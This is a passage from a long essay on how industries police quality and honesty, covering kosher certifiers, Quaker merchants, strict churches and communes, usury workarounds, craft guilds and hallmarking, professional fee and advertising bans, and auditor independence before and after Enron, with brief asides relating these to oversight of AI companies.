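A food company chooses its kosher certifier and pays for the inspection, just as polluting plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. Rosenberg partly remedied this conflict of interest by having the company pay the Orthodox Union's central office, which gave its inspectors a fixed salary whether or not a product passed. The inspector gains nothing by being lenient, but the Orthodox Union still loses a fee whenever it turns a company away, so salaries alone cannot explain why the system works.

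More importantly, a food company wants a symbol that strict customers trust, which a lenient certifier cannot sell it, while a driver needs only a certificate that the state will accept. Lytton describes these customers, roughly a million people who eat only kosher food, as unusually watchful. They call a certifier if, for example, a product labelled dairy-free lists milk as an ingredient, and they warn others about certifiers they distrust.

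But shoppers can spot only mistakes that appear on the packet. If a factory secretly uses a forbidden fat, they may never find out, and then Shapiro's price premium cannot deter the cheating. Other certifiers, who have the expertise to judge what happens inside a factory, help to detect such violations. For example, ice cream made with non-kosher vanilla extract is not kosher. If another organisation certified the extract, the ice cream's certifier therefore checks that organisation's standards and inspections, and can refuse products that organisation has certified. Because the large certifiers approve both ingredients and finished foods, each depends on the others' acceptance.

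Belief also matters. Many religious Jews regard causing another Jew to eat forbidden food as a grievous sin, so an inspector may refuse to cut corners even when nobody would notice. Some staff at AI companies may have this kind of conviction about their own work.

Paid inspection can fail badly without these supports. A private auditor rated the Peanut Corporation of America "superior" shortly before its products caused a salmonella outbreak that killed nine people. Few shoppers would have known the auditor's name, so the auditor had little reputation with them to lose.

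Certified factories seem to break kosher rules rarely. The Orthodox Union certifies half a million products each year. Its lawyers investigate about 500 for questionable use of its symbol and act against about 50, or one in 10,000 certified products. That count excludes cases nobody reported. New York State's inspectors, who are more independent, made more than 3,700 visits to nearly 900 factories between 2005 and 2010, found four violations and issued 16 warnings. The best outside evidence stops there, because budget cuts eliminated ten of the state's eleven kosher inspectors in 2011.

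Butchers remain the weak point in kosher certification. In 2013, a private investigator filmed the owner of Doheny Meats, a leading kosher supplier in Los Angeles, bringing in boxes of meat while the kosher supervisor was away. The shop's certifier withdrew its approval just before Passover. Substituting cheaper meat was still profitable, and an outsider rather than the certifier had exposed it.

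Food manufacturers face intense competition, including from companies that ignore kosher rules. For most of them, though, certification costs little and brings in customers, so the norm largely pays for itself. The early New York butchers found the norm harder to keep because it took a large part of their margin, and many of them broke it.

### Did discipline make Quakers rich?

The Quakers, or Society of Friends, were a radical Protestant movement that began in England in the mid-seventeenth century. Their leader George Fox told merchants to "keep to yea and nay", meaning that their plain word should be enough. By that standard, a shopkeeper who asked for ten shillings while hoping for eight was telling a kind of lie, so many Quakers set one price and refused to haggle. Fox later wrote that customers had learned that a child sent to a Quaker's shop would be treated the same as an adult.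 A seller who sets a fixed price loses some sales, but can also attract customers who dislike bargaining or are bad at it.

Quakers also warned one another about debt. From 1692, their yearly meeting in London told members not to delay paying debts or take on more trade than they could manage, and it repeated this warning 26 times by 1797. In the traditional account, given by Quakers in the World, local communities watched over members' businesses to prevent excessive debt and expelled ("disowned") those who fell short and did not change. They also had a selfish reason to prevent it. As Discovering Quakers' *Questioning the Quaker Foundations of British Businesses* explains, Quakers lent to and traded with one another so much that one bankruptcy could ruin many of them.

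Many historians have credited this discipline with making Quakers rich. Ann Prior and Maurice Kirby, as summarised by the Susanna Wesley Foundation, argued that Quakers stood out for honesty at a time when bad debts and fraudulent bankruptcies were common. A lender who trusts a borrower can spend less on checking and ask for less security, which gives the borrower an advantage over rivals.

In *Quakers, Coercion and pre-modern Growth*, Sahle (2018) tested this account against the minutes of London Quaker meetings from the 1660s to 1800. For about a century, the meetings rarely punished anyone for business offences. Quaker merchants in financial trouble wrote about bankruptcy and debtors' prison, but not about being disowned. Disownments for business offences rose sharply only from the 1750s. By then Quakers had been prominent in Atlantic trade for decades, so fear of being disowned cannot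 explain their rise.

The Quakers' principles were not unusual either. Earlier historians had read only Quaker writings. In *An investigation of Early Modern Quakers' Business Ethics* (2015), Sahle compared these with Anglican and other Protestant sermons and with merchants' handbooks. All condemned fraud, luxury and reckless borrowing, often with the same Bible verses.

Even the size of the Quakers' success is uncertain. Sahle reports that they made up at most 1.8 per cent of London's population but about 17 per cent of its export merchants. The second figure seems to rest on ten Quakers among 59 leading merchants in the port records of 1686. Quakers made up only 2.4 per cent of London's 850 wealthiest merchants. The evidence from Philadelphia is stronger. In 1769, Quakers were at most a seventh of the population there but more than half of those who paid over £100 in tax.

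Sahle suggests that Quakers prospered because they had better information. Their congregations on both sides of the Atlantic wrote to one another constantly, and a Quaker who moved or travelled carried a certificate of good character and could expect hospitality and introductions from local Quakers. Quakers also raised money through family and religious ties. When the promoters of the Stockton and Darlington Railway sought £100,000 in 1818, Quakers provided about £80,000, according to the Susanna Wesley Foundation. These networks probably explain more of the Quakers' early success than discipline does, though the two are hard to separate fully, because a certificate of good character is useful only if congregations sometimes refuse to give one.

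Sahle attributes the Quakers' later strictness to their damaged reputation. During the Seven Years War, critics accused the Quakers who governed Pennsylvania of using pacifism to hide their greed, and Friends responded by policing their members. The history blog Boston 1775 (2022) objects that disownments were rising by 1750, before some of these events, and that marriage offences accounted for almost half of all disownments between 1750 and 1800. Caron (2022), in a favourable review of Sahle's later book on the Quakers, noted that it names marriage to outsiders as the main cause of disownment in one place and debt in another. Business conduct was therefore at most one part of a wider tightening of the rules.

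Quaker merchants had no protection from competitors of other faiths, and some of their rules clearly cost them money. In 1719, the yearly meeting forbade members to buy goods they had reason to think were smuggled, which were cheap because nobody had paid duty on them. Between 1693 and 1786, the meeting warned members eleven times against cheating the government of taxes, which suggests that some kept doing it. A disowned merchant lost only the business that came through other Quakers and could still trade with the rest of London, unlike an outcaste in Akerlof's model.

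Sahle accepts that the first Quakers may have been more honest than their neighbours. Joining the movement meant risking prison and sometimes death, and few people would have done that without taking its principles seriously.

### Why a church might demand sacrifices

The economist Laurence Iannaccone turned that observation into a general theory in *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992), where he asked why groups with strange rules and apparently wasteful prohibitions do so well. He treated a religious group as a club in which each member benefits from the others' participation. Singing, mutual aid and teaching improve when everyone joins in, but a half-hearted member can enjoy them while contributing little.

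Suppose 60 committed members of a congregation each give ten hours a week and 40 half-hearted members each give one, an average of 6.4. A committed member gets a benefit of 1 from each hour of this average, and a half-hearted member gets 0.2. The church then requires odd clothes and bans alcohol, which reduces every member's benefit by 3. The half-hearted members leave, because even if everyone else gave ten hours, they would get at most 2 before the reduction. The average rises to ten, and each committed member now gets 10 minus 3, or 7. This is more than the earlier 6.4, although the rule itself produces nothing.

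A church cannot easily measure its members' sincerity, but it can see whether they follow rules about dress and drinking. Such rules also make life outside the group less attractive, so members who stay spend more of their time within it. In *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* (1994), Iannaccone added that strictness helps only up to a point, because excessive demands drive out committed members too. British Quakers may have passed that point. They disowned members for marrying outsiders until about 1860, when they dropped the rule after a long decline in membership.

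Communes are a good place to test the theory because members who share work and property have many chances to do less than their share. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) collected the rules of 83 nineteenth-century American communes, including bans on certain food and drink, restrictions on dress and limits on private property. Religious communes with more of these costly requirements lasted longer. In secular communes, the number of requirements made no apparent difference.

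The result only partly supports Iannaccone, because his reasoning should apply to secular groups too. Sosis and others have suggested that sacrifice builds trust when repeated rituals connect it to beliefs about the supernatural. A later study of college fraternities, which Sosis co-wrote, found that differences in what fraternities demanded did not explain differences in trust among their members. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since a commune that lasts eighty years has more time to make rules than one that fails after two.

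Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone*, cite a count of 143 communes between 1776 and 1900, in which 63 per cent of the religious ones and 17 per cent of the secular ones lasted ten years. They found a much smaller gap among the 454 modern communes they followed from 1995 to 2000, when 86 per cent of religious communes and 78 per cent of the others survived. The difference was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for size, age, land ownership and several other features. Joining fees and shared income, two costly requirements, had no significant effect on survival either.

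This evidence against the theory is weaker than it first appears. The full comparison covered only 233 communes, few of which closed, and in its best estimate religious communes still had about 50 per cent better odds of survival. The directories behind the study also left out monasteries and the colonies of the Hutterites, a strict Christian group that shares all property, so few of the most demanding communities were included.

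Communes competed for members more than for customers. Many grew much of their own food, and those that sold goods had an advantage over ordinary firms because their members accepted the loss of wages and worked for their keep. The Oneida Community, a religious commune in New York State that sold animal traps and silverware, did well in business, but its members quarrelled over its leadership and marriage rules. In 1881 it became a joint-stock company, which went on making silverware long after the members had stopped sharing their property.

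### The ban on interest

Jewish, Christian and Islamic law all restricted lending at interest. The medieval Catholic Church treated any charge for a loan as the sin of usury, and in 1179 a church council denied open usurers communion and Christian burial. The ban had some effect, as merchants sometimes left money in their wills to repay interest they had taken. But merchants needed credit to trade, and those who could not borrow risked losing business to those who could.

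Lawyers and theologians therefore looked for permitted contracts that would have the same effect. In the "triple contract", an investor put, say, 100 into a merchant's business as a partner, hoping for a profit of about 10. The investor then gave up 3 of the expected profit in return for the merchant's guarantee of the original 100, and sold the remaining 7, which was uncertain, for a guaranteed 5. The partnership, the insurance and the sale were each lawful, and together they gave the investor 105 whatever happened, just as a loan at 5 per cent would. The theologian Johann Eck defended the arrangement in a public debate at Bologna in 1515. Pope Sixtus V condemned it in 1586, but people kept using it.

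Similar contracts are common today. Observant Jews can use a *heter iska*, which describes a loan as an investment in the borrower's business. The borrower owes a share of any profit, but can claim a loss only with evidence so hard to provide that most borrowers pay an agreed sum instead. An Islamic bank may use *murabaha*. For example, it buys a car for 10,000 and resells it to a customer for 11,000, payable in a year, instead of lending the customer the money to buy it.

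Defenders of these contracts reply that the legal form matters, because the bank owns the car for a time and bears the risk of losing it, and the debt should not grow if the customer pays late. These differences are real but usually small. If the lender receives the same fixed return whether the borrower's venture succeeds or fails, the ban has survived mostly in name and adds some paperwork.

Neither party to a triple contract had reason to expose the evasion, because the borrower wanted the money and the lender wanted the 5 per cent. A kosher shopper who finds milk in a dairy-free biscuit, by contrast, has been cheated and may complain. Religious authorities could inspect the wording of triple contracts, but strict enforcement would have cut off credit to their own followers while lenders of other faiths kept offering it.

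## Craft guilds and the hallmarking of gold and silver

A craft guild was an association of the masters who practised one trade in one area, such as the weavers of a town. The masters were employers, so a guild was closer to a trade association than to a union. Unlike a congregation, a guild had legal power over competitors, because the authorities gave its members the exclusive right to practise their trade. Guilds also set rules on quality and training that could be expensive to follow. Because they shut out competitors, they could keep prices high and use the profits to pay for those standards. Many guilds lasted for centuries, but historians disagree about whether their standards lasted as long.

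### How guild rules worked

A boy who wanted to join a trade usually served several years as an apprentice, for little or no pay. He then worked for other masters as a journeyman, often moving from town to town. To become a master himself, he might have to submit a "masterpiece" for the guild to judge. He also paid an entry fee, which averaged more than a year's income, according to Sheilagh Ogilvie's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guilds*.

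Guild inspectors checked finished goods. In cloth towns, they examined each piece and sealed those that passed. They could confiscate or deface cloth that failed, and selling it was often illegal. Courts also enforced other guild rules. *The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie 2014) describes a German court that fined a weaver a maidservant's yearly wage in 1669 for letting a female servant weave. In 1662, a Bohemian court fined three villagers for buying cheap clothes from tailors outside the guild.

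### Did the inspections improve quality?

A seal that buyers trusted could protect careful weavers from careless ones whose cloth looked just as good. A guild could also make apprentices serve their full term, so that masters did not lose them early to rivals.

The historian S. R. Epstein argued that guilds did bring such benefits. *Can We Rehabilitate the Guilds?*, Ogilvie's reply to him, quotes his view that guilds' "aggregate social benefits outweighed their costs". Epstein pointed out that most guild statutes mention quality and that guilds fined many members for poor work, which he took as a sign that they were serious about it. He argued that a minimum standard made goods more uniform, so buyers knew what they were getting, and that town guilds making fine goods had protected their brand names.

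Ogilvie's main evidence comes from Württemberg, a duchy in south-west Germany, where the account books of a guild that wove worsted, a smooth woollen cloth, survive from the late sixteenth to the late eighteenth century. Only 12 to 35 per cent of the articles in the weavers' ordinances concerned quality. The guild fined many members for bad cloth, but these fines were lower than those for any other kind of offence. Merchants soon began to inspect the cloth themselves when they bought it. One German guild inspector complained in 1660 that the sealing was done very badly and that anyone who said so made enemies.

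Epstein and Ogilvie drew opposite conclusions from the same long list of fines. Suppose a weaver saves 3 coins on each shoddy cloth and inspectors catch one in five. He gains by cheating if the fine is below 15 coins, so the guild will keep collecting fines. Low fines don't prove that cheating was profitable, since a weaver might also lose the rejected cloth. But if offences stayed common for two centuries, the penalties were probably too weak.

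In 1661, the weaver Jacob Zeyher's guild refused to seal his cloths, which it called "absolutely terrible" and very cheap. Zeyher replied that his customers in another town wanted them that way. Epstein thought the guild was protecting its trademark. Ogilvie answers that Zeyher would also have sold the cloth without a seal, and the guild would not allow that either. If she is right, the guild was doing more than protecting its mark, because unsealed cloth would not have misled anyone about what the seal meant.

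Epstein (2008) objected in *Craft guilds in the pre‐modern economy* that Ogilvie had wrongly presented the Württemberg industry as typical of Europe, when its guilds controlled villages as well as towns. His supporters added that the industry made low-quality goods. Ogilvie replied that guilds controlled rural producers across much of central and southern Europe, and that England and the Low Countries were the exceptions. She also cited similar problems in London, where about 30 per cent of the members of the Apothecaries' and Stationers' Companies broke company rules in the early seventeenth century. The pewterers' company fined provincial workshops on flimsy pretexts and shared the proceeds with the Crown.

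Ogilvie answers the point about villages well, but one guild's accounts cannot show how strict guilds were across a continent, and Epstein was right to ask for more figures from more regions. Ogilvie later assembled 17,384 observations of guilds in 23 European societies over nine centuries. According to AIER, an American free-market research institute, more than 5,000 are quantitative and more than 12,000 qualitative. She concluded from them that guilds sometimes benefited the public but mainly enriched their members. The observations cover much besides quality and depend on which records survived, so the total overstates how much is known about inspection. Epstein died in 2007 and could not respond.

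The evidence on training is also mixed. Ogilvie accepts that guild apprenticeships probably did some good, but a third to a half of apprentices dropped out, and 60 per cent of Italian guilds required no training. In the mid-eighteenth century, fewer than half of the new masters in the Paris goldsmiths' guild had completed a proper apprenticeship. A third were masters' sons who had not served one, and a quarter entered through special privileges. Masters who ran a guild had good reason to admit their own sons without checking their skill closely.

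### Why guilds lasted so long

Epstein attributed the guilds' "extraordinary longevity" partly to their usefulness and flexibility. In *Rehabilitating the guilds* (2008), Ogilvie argues that an institution's long survival does not show that it benefits the economy, because powerful people may keep it going for their own gain.

Suppose a guild's monopoly costs customers 100 a year. Guild members gain 80 of that, and the other 20 is lost because people buy less. The members then give 20 of their gain to the ruler. Society is worse off, but the guild is 60 better off and the ruler 20. Each customer loses too little to organise against them. Real guilds gave rulers taxes, gifts, cheap loans and political support, and rulers enforced their monopolies in return.

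Guilds spent heavily on keeping these privileges. Between 1598 and 1760, one German weavers' guild spent the equivalent of 115 days of a master's earnings each year on lobbying and disputes with outsiders. Epstein thought this was little per member and inferred that the monopoly did little harm. Ogilvie objects that the guild was the only bidder for its monopoly, so it could buy the privilege for much less than it was worth. Her objection is sound, but it leaves the size of the harm unknown.

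### What happened when outsiders competed

From about 1500, much of the cloth trade in England and the Low Countries moved to the countryside, where town guilds had little power. Only a quarter of the English guilds that existed in 1500 survived to 1600. By then even the powerful London companies could no longer regulate their members systematically. They kept their standards largely in name and turned increasingly to dinners and business contacts.

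In the eighteenth century, the West Riding of Yorkshire built Europe's most successful worsted industry on cloth that people called "cheap and nasty". No guild inspected the cloth, so merchants and customers checked it when they bought it. Competition did not always lower quality. Women in Venice made fine lace without a guild, and producers in northern Bohemia made fine linen. In many trades, merchants, towns or the state took over inspection.

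Elsewhere in Europe, guilds persuaded governments to keep competitors out. Most European states banned cheap ribbons from the Netherlands and Basel, which weavers made on a new kind of loom that guilds had opposed. These bans did not help exporters. In 1758, the French industrial inspector Simon Clicquot-Blervache complained that guilds and regulations held French goods to a standard that made them too expensive to compete abroad.

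When France abolished its guilds in 1791, tens of thousands of men and women applied to enter trades that had been closed to them, much as new firms multiplied in Germany's deregulated crafts after 2004. The wool industry in Brno, now in the Czech Republic, had grown rapidly after its guilds lost control over entry and technology in the 1760s. These cases are good evidence that guilds had kept people out and held back production, but weaker evidence about quality, because an industry can grow by making better goods or by making worse ones more cheaply.

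### Why hallmarking outlived the guilds

A goldsmith has at least as much reason to cheat as a weaver. A 5-gram ring of 18-carat gold contains 3.75 grams of pure gold, while a 14-carat ring of the same weight contains about 2.9 grams. If gold costs £100 a gram, a jeweller who sells the 14-carat ring as 18-carat gains over £80, and few customers could see the difference.

An English statute of 1300 required the wardens of the goldsmiths' craft to test silver and stamp it with a leopard's head before it left the maker's hands. The practice later took the name hallmarking from Goldsmiths' Hall in London, where makers brought their work for testing. The Goldsmiths' Company, the London guild, still runs one of Britain's four assay offices, which test precious metal. But jewellers no longer have to belong to the guild. Under the Hallmarking Act 1973, almost anyone may make and sell gold, as long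 as an assay office tests and marks any item above a small weight.

Testing precious metal is cheap and gives a definite answer, and nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI model is safe. In the traditional method for gold, an assayer weighs a small scraping, burns off the base metals in a furnace, dissolves any silver in acid and weighs what is left. If 150 milligrams remain from a 200-milligram sample, the gold is 18 carat, regardless of who weighs it. X-ray instruments can now measure the metal without a scraping. The British Hallmarking Council's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024* (2025) sets the maximum charge at £25 an article, which is small compared with the gain from cheating on a gold ring.

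The mark shows how pure the metal is, who submitted the item and which office tested it. If a ring turns out to be substandard twenty years later, the owner can trace the seller and the tester. A trader who sells unmarked metal as gold commits a crime, and forging a mark can lead to prison. In 2024, the Council gave an award to local enforcement officers in Hull who had uncovered a suspected hallmarking fraud of more than £400,000 and referred it to prosecutors.

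Jewellers choose an assay office and pay its fees, as plants in Gujarat did with their auditors. An office that passed bad metal would take a greater risk than those auditors did, since anyone can retest an item and its mark identifies the office. The King's Assay Master, a public official, also inspects the offices every year. But these safeguards still need monitoring. In 2024, the Council let two offices open branches on the premises of private companies, and some people complained that in-house testing gave those companies an unfair advantage.

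These features largely explain why hallmarking outlived the guild monopoly. Guild standards depended on limiting who could work, and they failed where the guild had no power over its competitors. Hallmarking applies to every seller in the country, including importers, so it could continue after the trade opened to newcomers. It also leaves buyers more choice than the Württemberg weavers' seal did. A jeweller may sell 9-carat gold, which is only 37.5 per cent pure, if it is marked as such. Ogilvie argues that the right way to deal with hidden quality is to tell buyers what they are getting and let them decide what to pay.

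Her warning about long survival also applies to hallmarking, whose seven centuries of use do not show that its benefits exceed its costs. The assay offices depend on hallmarking fees and campaign to keep it compulsory, and jewellers in the United States sell gold without a compulsory outside test.

### Hallmarking today

British offices marked 34.8 million articles in 2001 but only 7.76 million in 2024, a fall of 78 per cent. The 2024 total included 3.9 million silver and 3.5 million gold articles. About 38 per cent of that total carried marks under an international convention whose members recognise one another's tests. The British Hallmarking Council blames the decline on austerity, Brexit, changing tastes, the price of gold and fraudulent online sales. Jewellers who sell less need fewer hallmarks, so the fall alone does not show that more sellers are breaking the law.

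But evasion is a serious problem. Foreign sellers can reach British buyers through online marketplaces, while the local authority departments that enforce hallmarking law have lost more than half their funding in a decade. In an open letter, the UK Assay Offices (2025) warned that sellers outside the law were undercutting honest businesses, and asked Parliament to make the marketplaces responsible. Rural weavers once undercut town guilds in a similar way. A uniform legal duty doesn't protect the firms that obey it unless the authorities can enforce it against their rivals.

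Demand from buyers may not be strong enough to replace enforcement. Edinburgh Assay Office's *New YouGov Survey Shows Consumers Value Hallmarking Once They Understand its Purpose* (2026) reports the finding in its title, which implies that some buyers do not know what the mark is for. The office also has an interest in that finding. Evidence from India, where hallmarking silver is voluntary, is more encouraging. In September 2025, India added a six-character code that lets buyers check each piece. The Pioneer's *Over 77 lakh silver jewellery hallmarked with HUID number in 1 year* (2026) reports that jewellers had more than 7.7 million pieces marked with the code over the next year. In the financial year 2024–25, they had 3.2 million marked without one. The code may have made the mark more valuable to buyers, though other changes in the silver market could also explain the increase.

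In October 2025, the British government announced that it would abolish the British Hallmarking Council and move its work into the wider system of product regulation, as the Goldsmiths' Company's *Government announces plans to abolish the British Hallmarking Council* reports. The government kept compulsory hallmarking, and Jewellery Monthly noted that the 1973 Act remained in force and the assay offices' role was unchanged. Discussions about the Act's future were continuing in July 2026.

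## Professional ethics: auditors, engineers and lawyers

Lawyers, engineers and accountants kept several guild practices long after the guilds disappeared. In the United States they needed a licence for much of their work, and for most of the twentieth century their associations limited how members could compete. Codes of ethics banned advertising, bidding against a colleague on price and approaching a colleague's clients. The accountants' code counted even an uninvited telephone call as soliciting. These bans were newer than the professions, since early American accountants had handed out leaflets and advertised in city directories.

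The associations said the bans protected the public. A client can compare two engineers' fees quickly but may need years to find out which one designs better bridges. If clients choose on price, the engineer who spends the least time on each design can win the most work, and the people who cross the bridge bear the risk. The bans kept fees high enough for careful members to work carefully and still make a profit, but they raised careless members' fees just as much.

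### Fee schedules and advertisements

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Professional associations long argued that it did not cover "learned professions". The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975).

In 1971 the Goldfarbs were buying a house in Fairfax County, Virginia, and needed a lawyer to check the seller's legal title. The first lawyer they asked quoted 1 per cent of the property's value, the minimum fee that the county bar association recommended. They wrote to 36 others, and none of the 19 who replied offered to charge less. The county association had no power to punish anyone, but the state bar, which every Virginia lawyer had to join, had declared that it would presume misconduct if a lawyer habitually charged less than the minimum. It had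 never formally disciplined a lawyer for this, but lawyers evidently complied anyway. The US Supreme Court held that the county association's minimum fee schedule was price fixing. It added in a footnote that it might treat some professional practices more leniently than the same practices in an ordinary business.

Bans on advertising fell two years later, in *Bates v. State Bar of Arizona* (1977). John Bates and Van O'Steen ran a low-cost "legal clinic" in Phoenix and published a newspaper advertisement listing their fees for routine work such as uncontested divorces. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected their antitrust claim because Arizona's own supreme court had imposed the ban, and the Sherman Act does not apply to restraints that a state commands, but it ruled for them on free speech grounds. The bar had argued that advertising would lower the quality of legal work. The Court replied that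 a lawyer inclined to cut quality would do so regardless of the rule on advertising.

### The engineers' safety defence

The engineers had a better argument for their ban, because bad engineering can kill people. From 1964, the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade members to give a client any price information until the client had chosen an engineer. The client had to choose on reputation, then negotiate a fee, and could turn to another engineer only if the negotiation failed. If a client insisted on comparing prices, members had to withdraw.

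The Society argued that bidding would save clients money on design but cost them more on construction, because a wasteful structure is quicker to design than an efficient one. Engineers' fees made up about 5 per cent of construction costs, or $500,000 on a $10 million building. If a rival charges $400,000 but skimps on the design, so that the rest of the building costs 2 per cent more, the client saves $100,000 on the fee and pays an extra $190,000 for construction. The Society also argued that choosing the lowest bidder would endanger the public.

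In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the trial judge could strike down the engineers' ban on competitive bidding without examining whether bidding had ever led to dangerous work. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "Rule of Reason". Despite its name, this rule lets them consider only whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, not every reasonable argument for it. The engineers' ban plainly suppressed competition because it stopped all customers from comparing prices, on simple and complicated projects alike.

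The safety argument hurt the Society's case. Higher fees could protect the public only if the ban kept fees up, so by making the argument the Society confirmed the harm to competition. Congress had already decided that competition generally improves quality and safety as well as price, and the Court would not reopen that decision for one industry. It thought an exception for dangerous products, which would also cover cars, drugs and aircraft parts, would amount to repealing the Act. The Court was willing to assume that competition is "not entirely conducive to ethical behavior", and made no finding that bidding was safe, but it held that the danger was no defence.

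The judgment left several ways to protect quality:

- A client may ignore price when choosing an engineer, and an engineer acting alone may refuse to quote before understanding the job. Congress had told federal agencies to choose engineers much as the Society wanted.
- Congress may exempt an industry, as it had partly done for insurance and farm cooperatives, and professions may lobby for an exemption.
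- A profession may adopt ethical rules that regulate competition without suppressing it. The Society could ask the trial court to allow a narrower rule against deceptively low bids.

Justices Blackmun and Rehnquist wanted to leave open whether courts could ever count benefits other than competition in a profession's favour. They still voted against the engineers because the ban was far too broad. It stopped a client from consulting several engineers at once, even if the client had first given each one complete details of the project.

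The Society deleted the ban from its code. NSPE's *Engineering Ethics and Antitrust Law* (2025) notes that the Supreme Court relied on the case again in 2021, when it told college sports authorities to take their request for an exception to Congress. The same reasoning could hinder AI developers that want to agree on a slower pace.

### Auditors before and after the bans

An auditor checks a company's accounts for the benefit of investors, but the company pays the auditor. At a Senate hearing in 1933, Colonel Arthur Carter of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells proposed that Congress require companies to hire independent auditors. Senator Alben Barkley asked who would audit the auditors. "Our conscience," Carter replied. The exchange appears in *Independent Oversight of the Auditing Profession*, a 2007 speech by an official of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB),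 which Congress later created to inspect auditors. Congress accepted the proposal, and its new regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), left auditing standards to the profession.

*How the U.S. Accounting Profession Got Where It Is Today* (Zeff, 2003) describes how federal antitrust officials forced accountants to give up their bans on bidding and on soliciting clients. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the main professional body, dropped the bidding ban in 1972 and the solicitation ban by the end of the decade. Many large companies then began inviting several firms to bid for their audit. In 1980 the Institute's outgoing chairman complained that competition and growth had made some accountants "intensely commercial". In 1985 one of its committees warned that the profession was close to a crisis of confidence.

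The firms meanwhile shifted towards management consulting, which was more profitable. In 1975, auditing brought in about 70 per cent of the revenue of the eight largest firms and consulting about 11 per cent. By 1998, auditing brought in just over 30 per cent and consulting about 45 per cent. These figures come from a US government paper for the OECD's *Roundtable on Competition and Regulation in Auditing and Related Professions* (2009). Some firms required auditors to sell consulting to the companies they audited, and penalised auditors whose strictness put those sales at risk.

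Arthur Andersen, one of the Big Eight accounting firms, once attracted clients by being strict. Its partners reasoned that a successful company wanted an auditor who would keep it out of trouble, and for a time the firm's audit revenue grew quickly after it took tough positions. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. Enron had hidden large debts and losses, and went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen's staff had destroyed documents about the audit, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Its clients left and it stopped auditing public companies. The firm did not recover, even though the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

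From the late 1970s, accounting firms reviewed one another's work under a system the Institute had set up to head off legislation. The SEC's chief accountant predicted "mutual back scratching". In 25 years, the reviewers never issued an adverse or qualified report on a major firm, and they cleared Andersen after Enron had admitted its accounting errors. Unlike a kosher certifier, an audit firm gained nothing by exposing another firm, which might later review it.

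### Competition, consulting or weaker liability?

Competition for clients, consulting fees and weaker legal liability could each have made auditors more willing to give in to clients. Suppose an auditor expects to earn $2 million from a client in future years, and refusing to approve doubtful accounts carries a 25 per cent risk of losing that client. Refusing costs $0.5 million on average. If approving the accounts carries a 1 per cent risk of a scandal that costs the auditor $100 million, approval costs $1 million on average, so the auditor refuses.

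Any of the three changes could reverse that decision. If rivals are soliciting the client and refusing loses it three times in four, refusing costs $1.5 million. If consulting raises the value of the client to $6 million, refusing also costs $1.5 million, even if the risk of losing the client hasn't changed. If a change in the law cuts the cost of a scandal to $40 million, approval costs only $0.4 million.

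The causes also interact. Dewatripont and Tirole would point out that competition reduces the profit on each audit. If that profit falls by two thirds while the risk of losing the client triples, refusing still costs $0.5 million, so the auditor still refuses. But if the auditor also sells the client profitable consulting, it has much more to lose, and competition for the audit seriously threatens its honesty. By this reasoning, the end of the bans may have done the most damage where consulting was growing.

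The timing of the decline fits competition and consulting better than weaker liability. The Supreme Court ended investors' right to sue those who only assist a securities fraud in 1994, and a 1995 law made most auditors who had not knowingly broken the law liable only for their own share of investors' losses. The profession's leaders had begun warning of a decline before either change, so the changes cannot explain how it began, though they may have made the late 1990s worse. Zeff adds that clients' executives increasingly received bonuses and stock options that rose in value with reported profits, so they pressed auditors harder to accept flattering accounts.

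Serious failures also happened while the bans were in force. In 1938, managers of the drug company McKesson & Robbins were found to have overstated its inventory and the money customers owed it by about $20 million. Its auditor, Price Waterhouse, had not checked the inventory. The firm protested that management had told it to skip some checks, and that the company's president, who led the fraud, had decided how much it should examine. In 1970 the Penn Central railroad went bankrupt, and the SEC later found that its auditor had accepted management's justifications too readily. The profession was also already eager to promote itself and expand by 1962, according to *I ask the profession to stand still* (Doron, 2011).

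But *Could Accounting Have Saved Itself from the Antitrust Laws?* (Doron, 2023), by the same historian, draws on government records of the antitrust investigations and finds that officials understood little about auditing and that the Institute was reluctant to argue its case. He notes that many observers consider the result a serious misuse of antitrust law.

Competition probably did make audits worse, but most of the direct evidence is the testimony of accountants and the order of events. Nobody can easily tell whether the average audit of 1985 was worse than that of 1965, because judging an audit properly means redoing it. New York's vehicle inspections are stronger evidence that competition makes inspectors lenient. The older scandals suggest that the bans had limited, but not removed, a weakness that was there from the start. The company being audited chose and paid its auditor, and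 nobody independent reviewed the result.

### Did public inspection improve audits?

After Enron and an even larger fraud at the telephone company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 almost unanimously. The Act limited the consulting that auditors could sell to companies they audited, required the partner in charge of an audit to hand over after five years, and created the PCAOB to inspect audit firms and punish bad work. According to the US government's paper for the OECD, the reforms raised companies' audit bills by about 45 per cent. Because every listed company had to comply, honest auditors no longer had to fear being undercut by rivals that skipped these safeguards.

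The Act fixed only part of the incentive problem. Unlike the plants under Gujarat's new system, American companies still choose and pay their auditors, although a committee of independent directors now makes the decision.

A staff report from the PCAOB, which inspects audit firms, found that audit quality continued to improve across a broad range of firms in 2025 (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*). The six largest firms also had better results in the inspection reports published in August 2026 (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*). Such figures can improve because auditors do better work, but also because inspectors choose easier audits to examine or become more lenient.

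A comparison between countries gives more independent evidence. For years, China and several European countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors on their territory, even those auditing companies listed in the United States. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux found that foreign auditors the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, than those it could not inspect. The two groups had not differed noticeably before inspections began. This suggests that the prospect of inspection made auditors more willing to report bad news.

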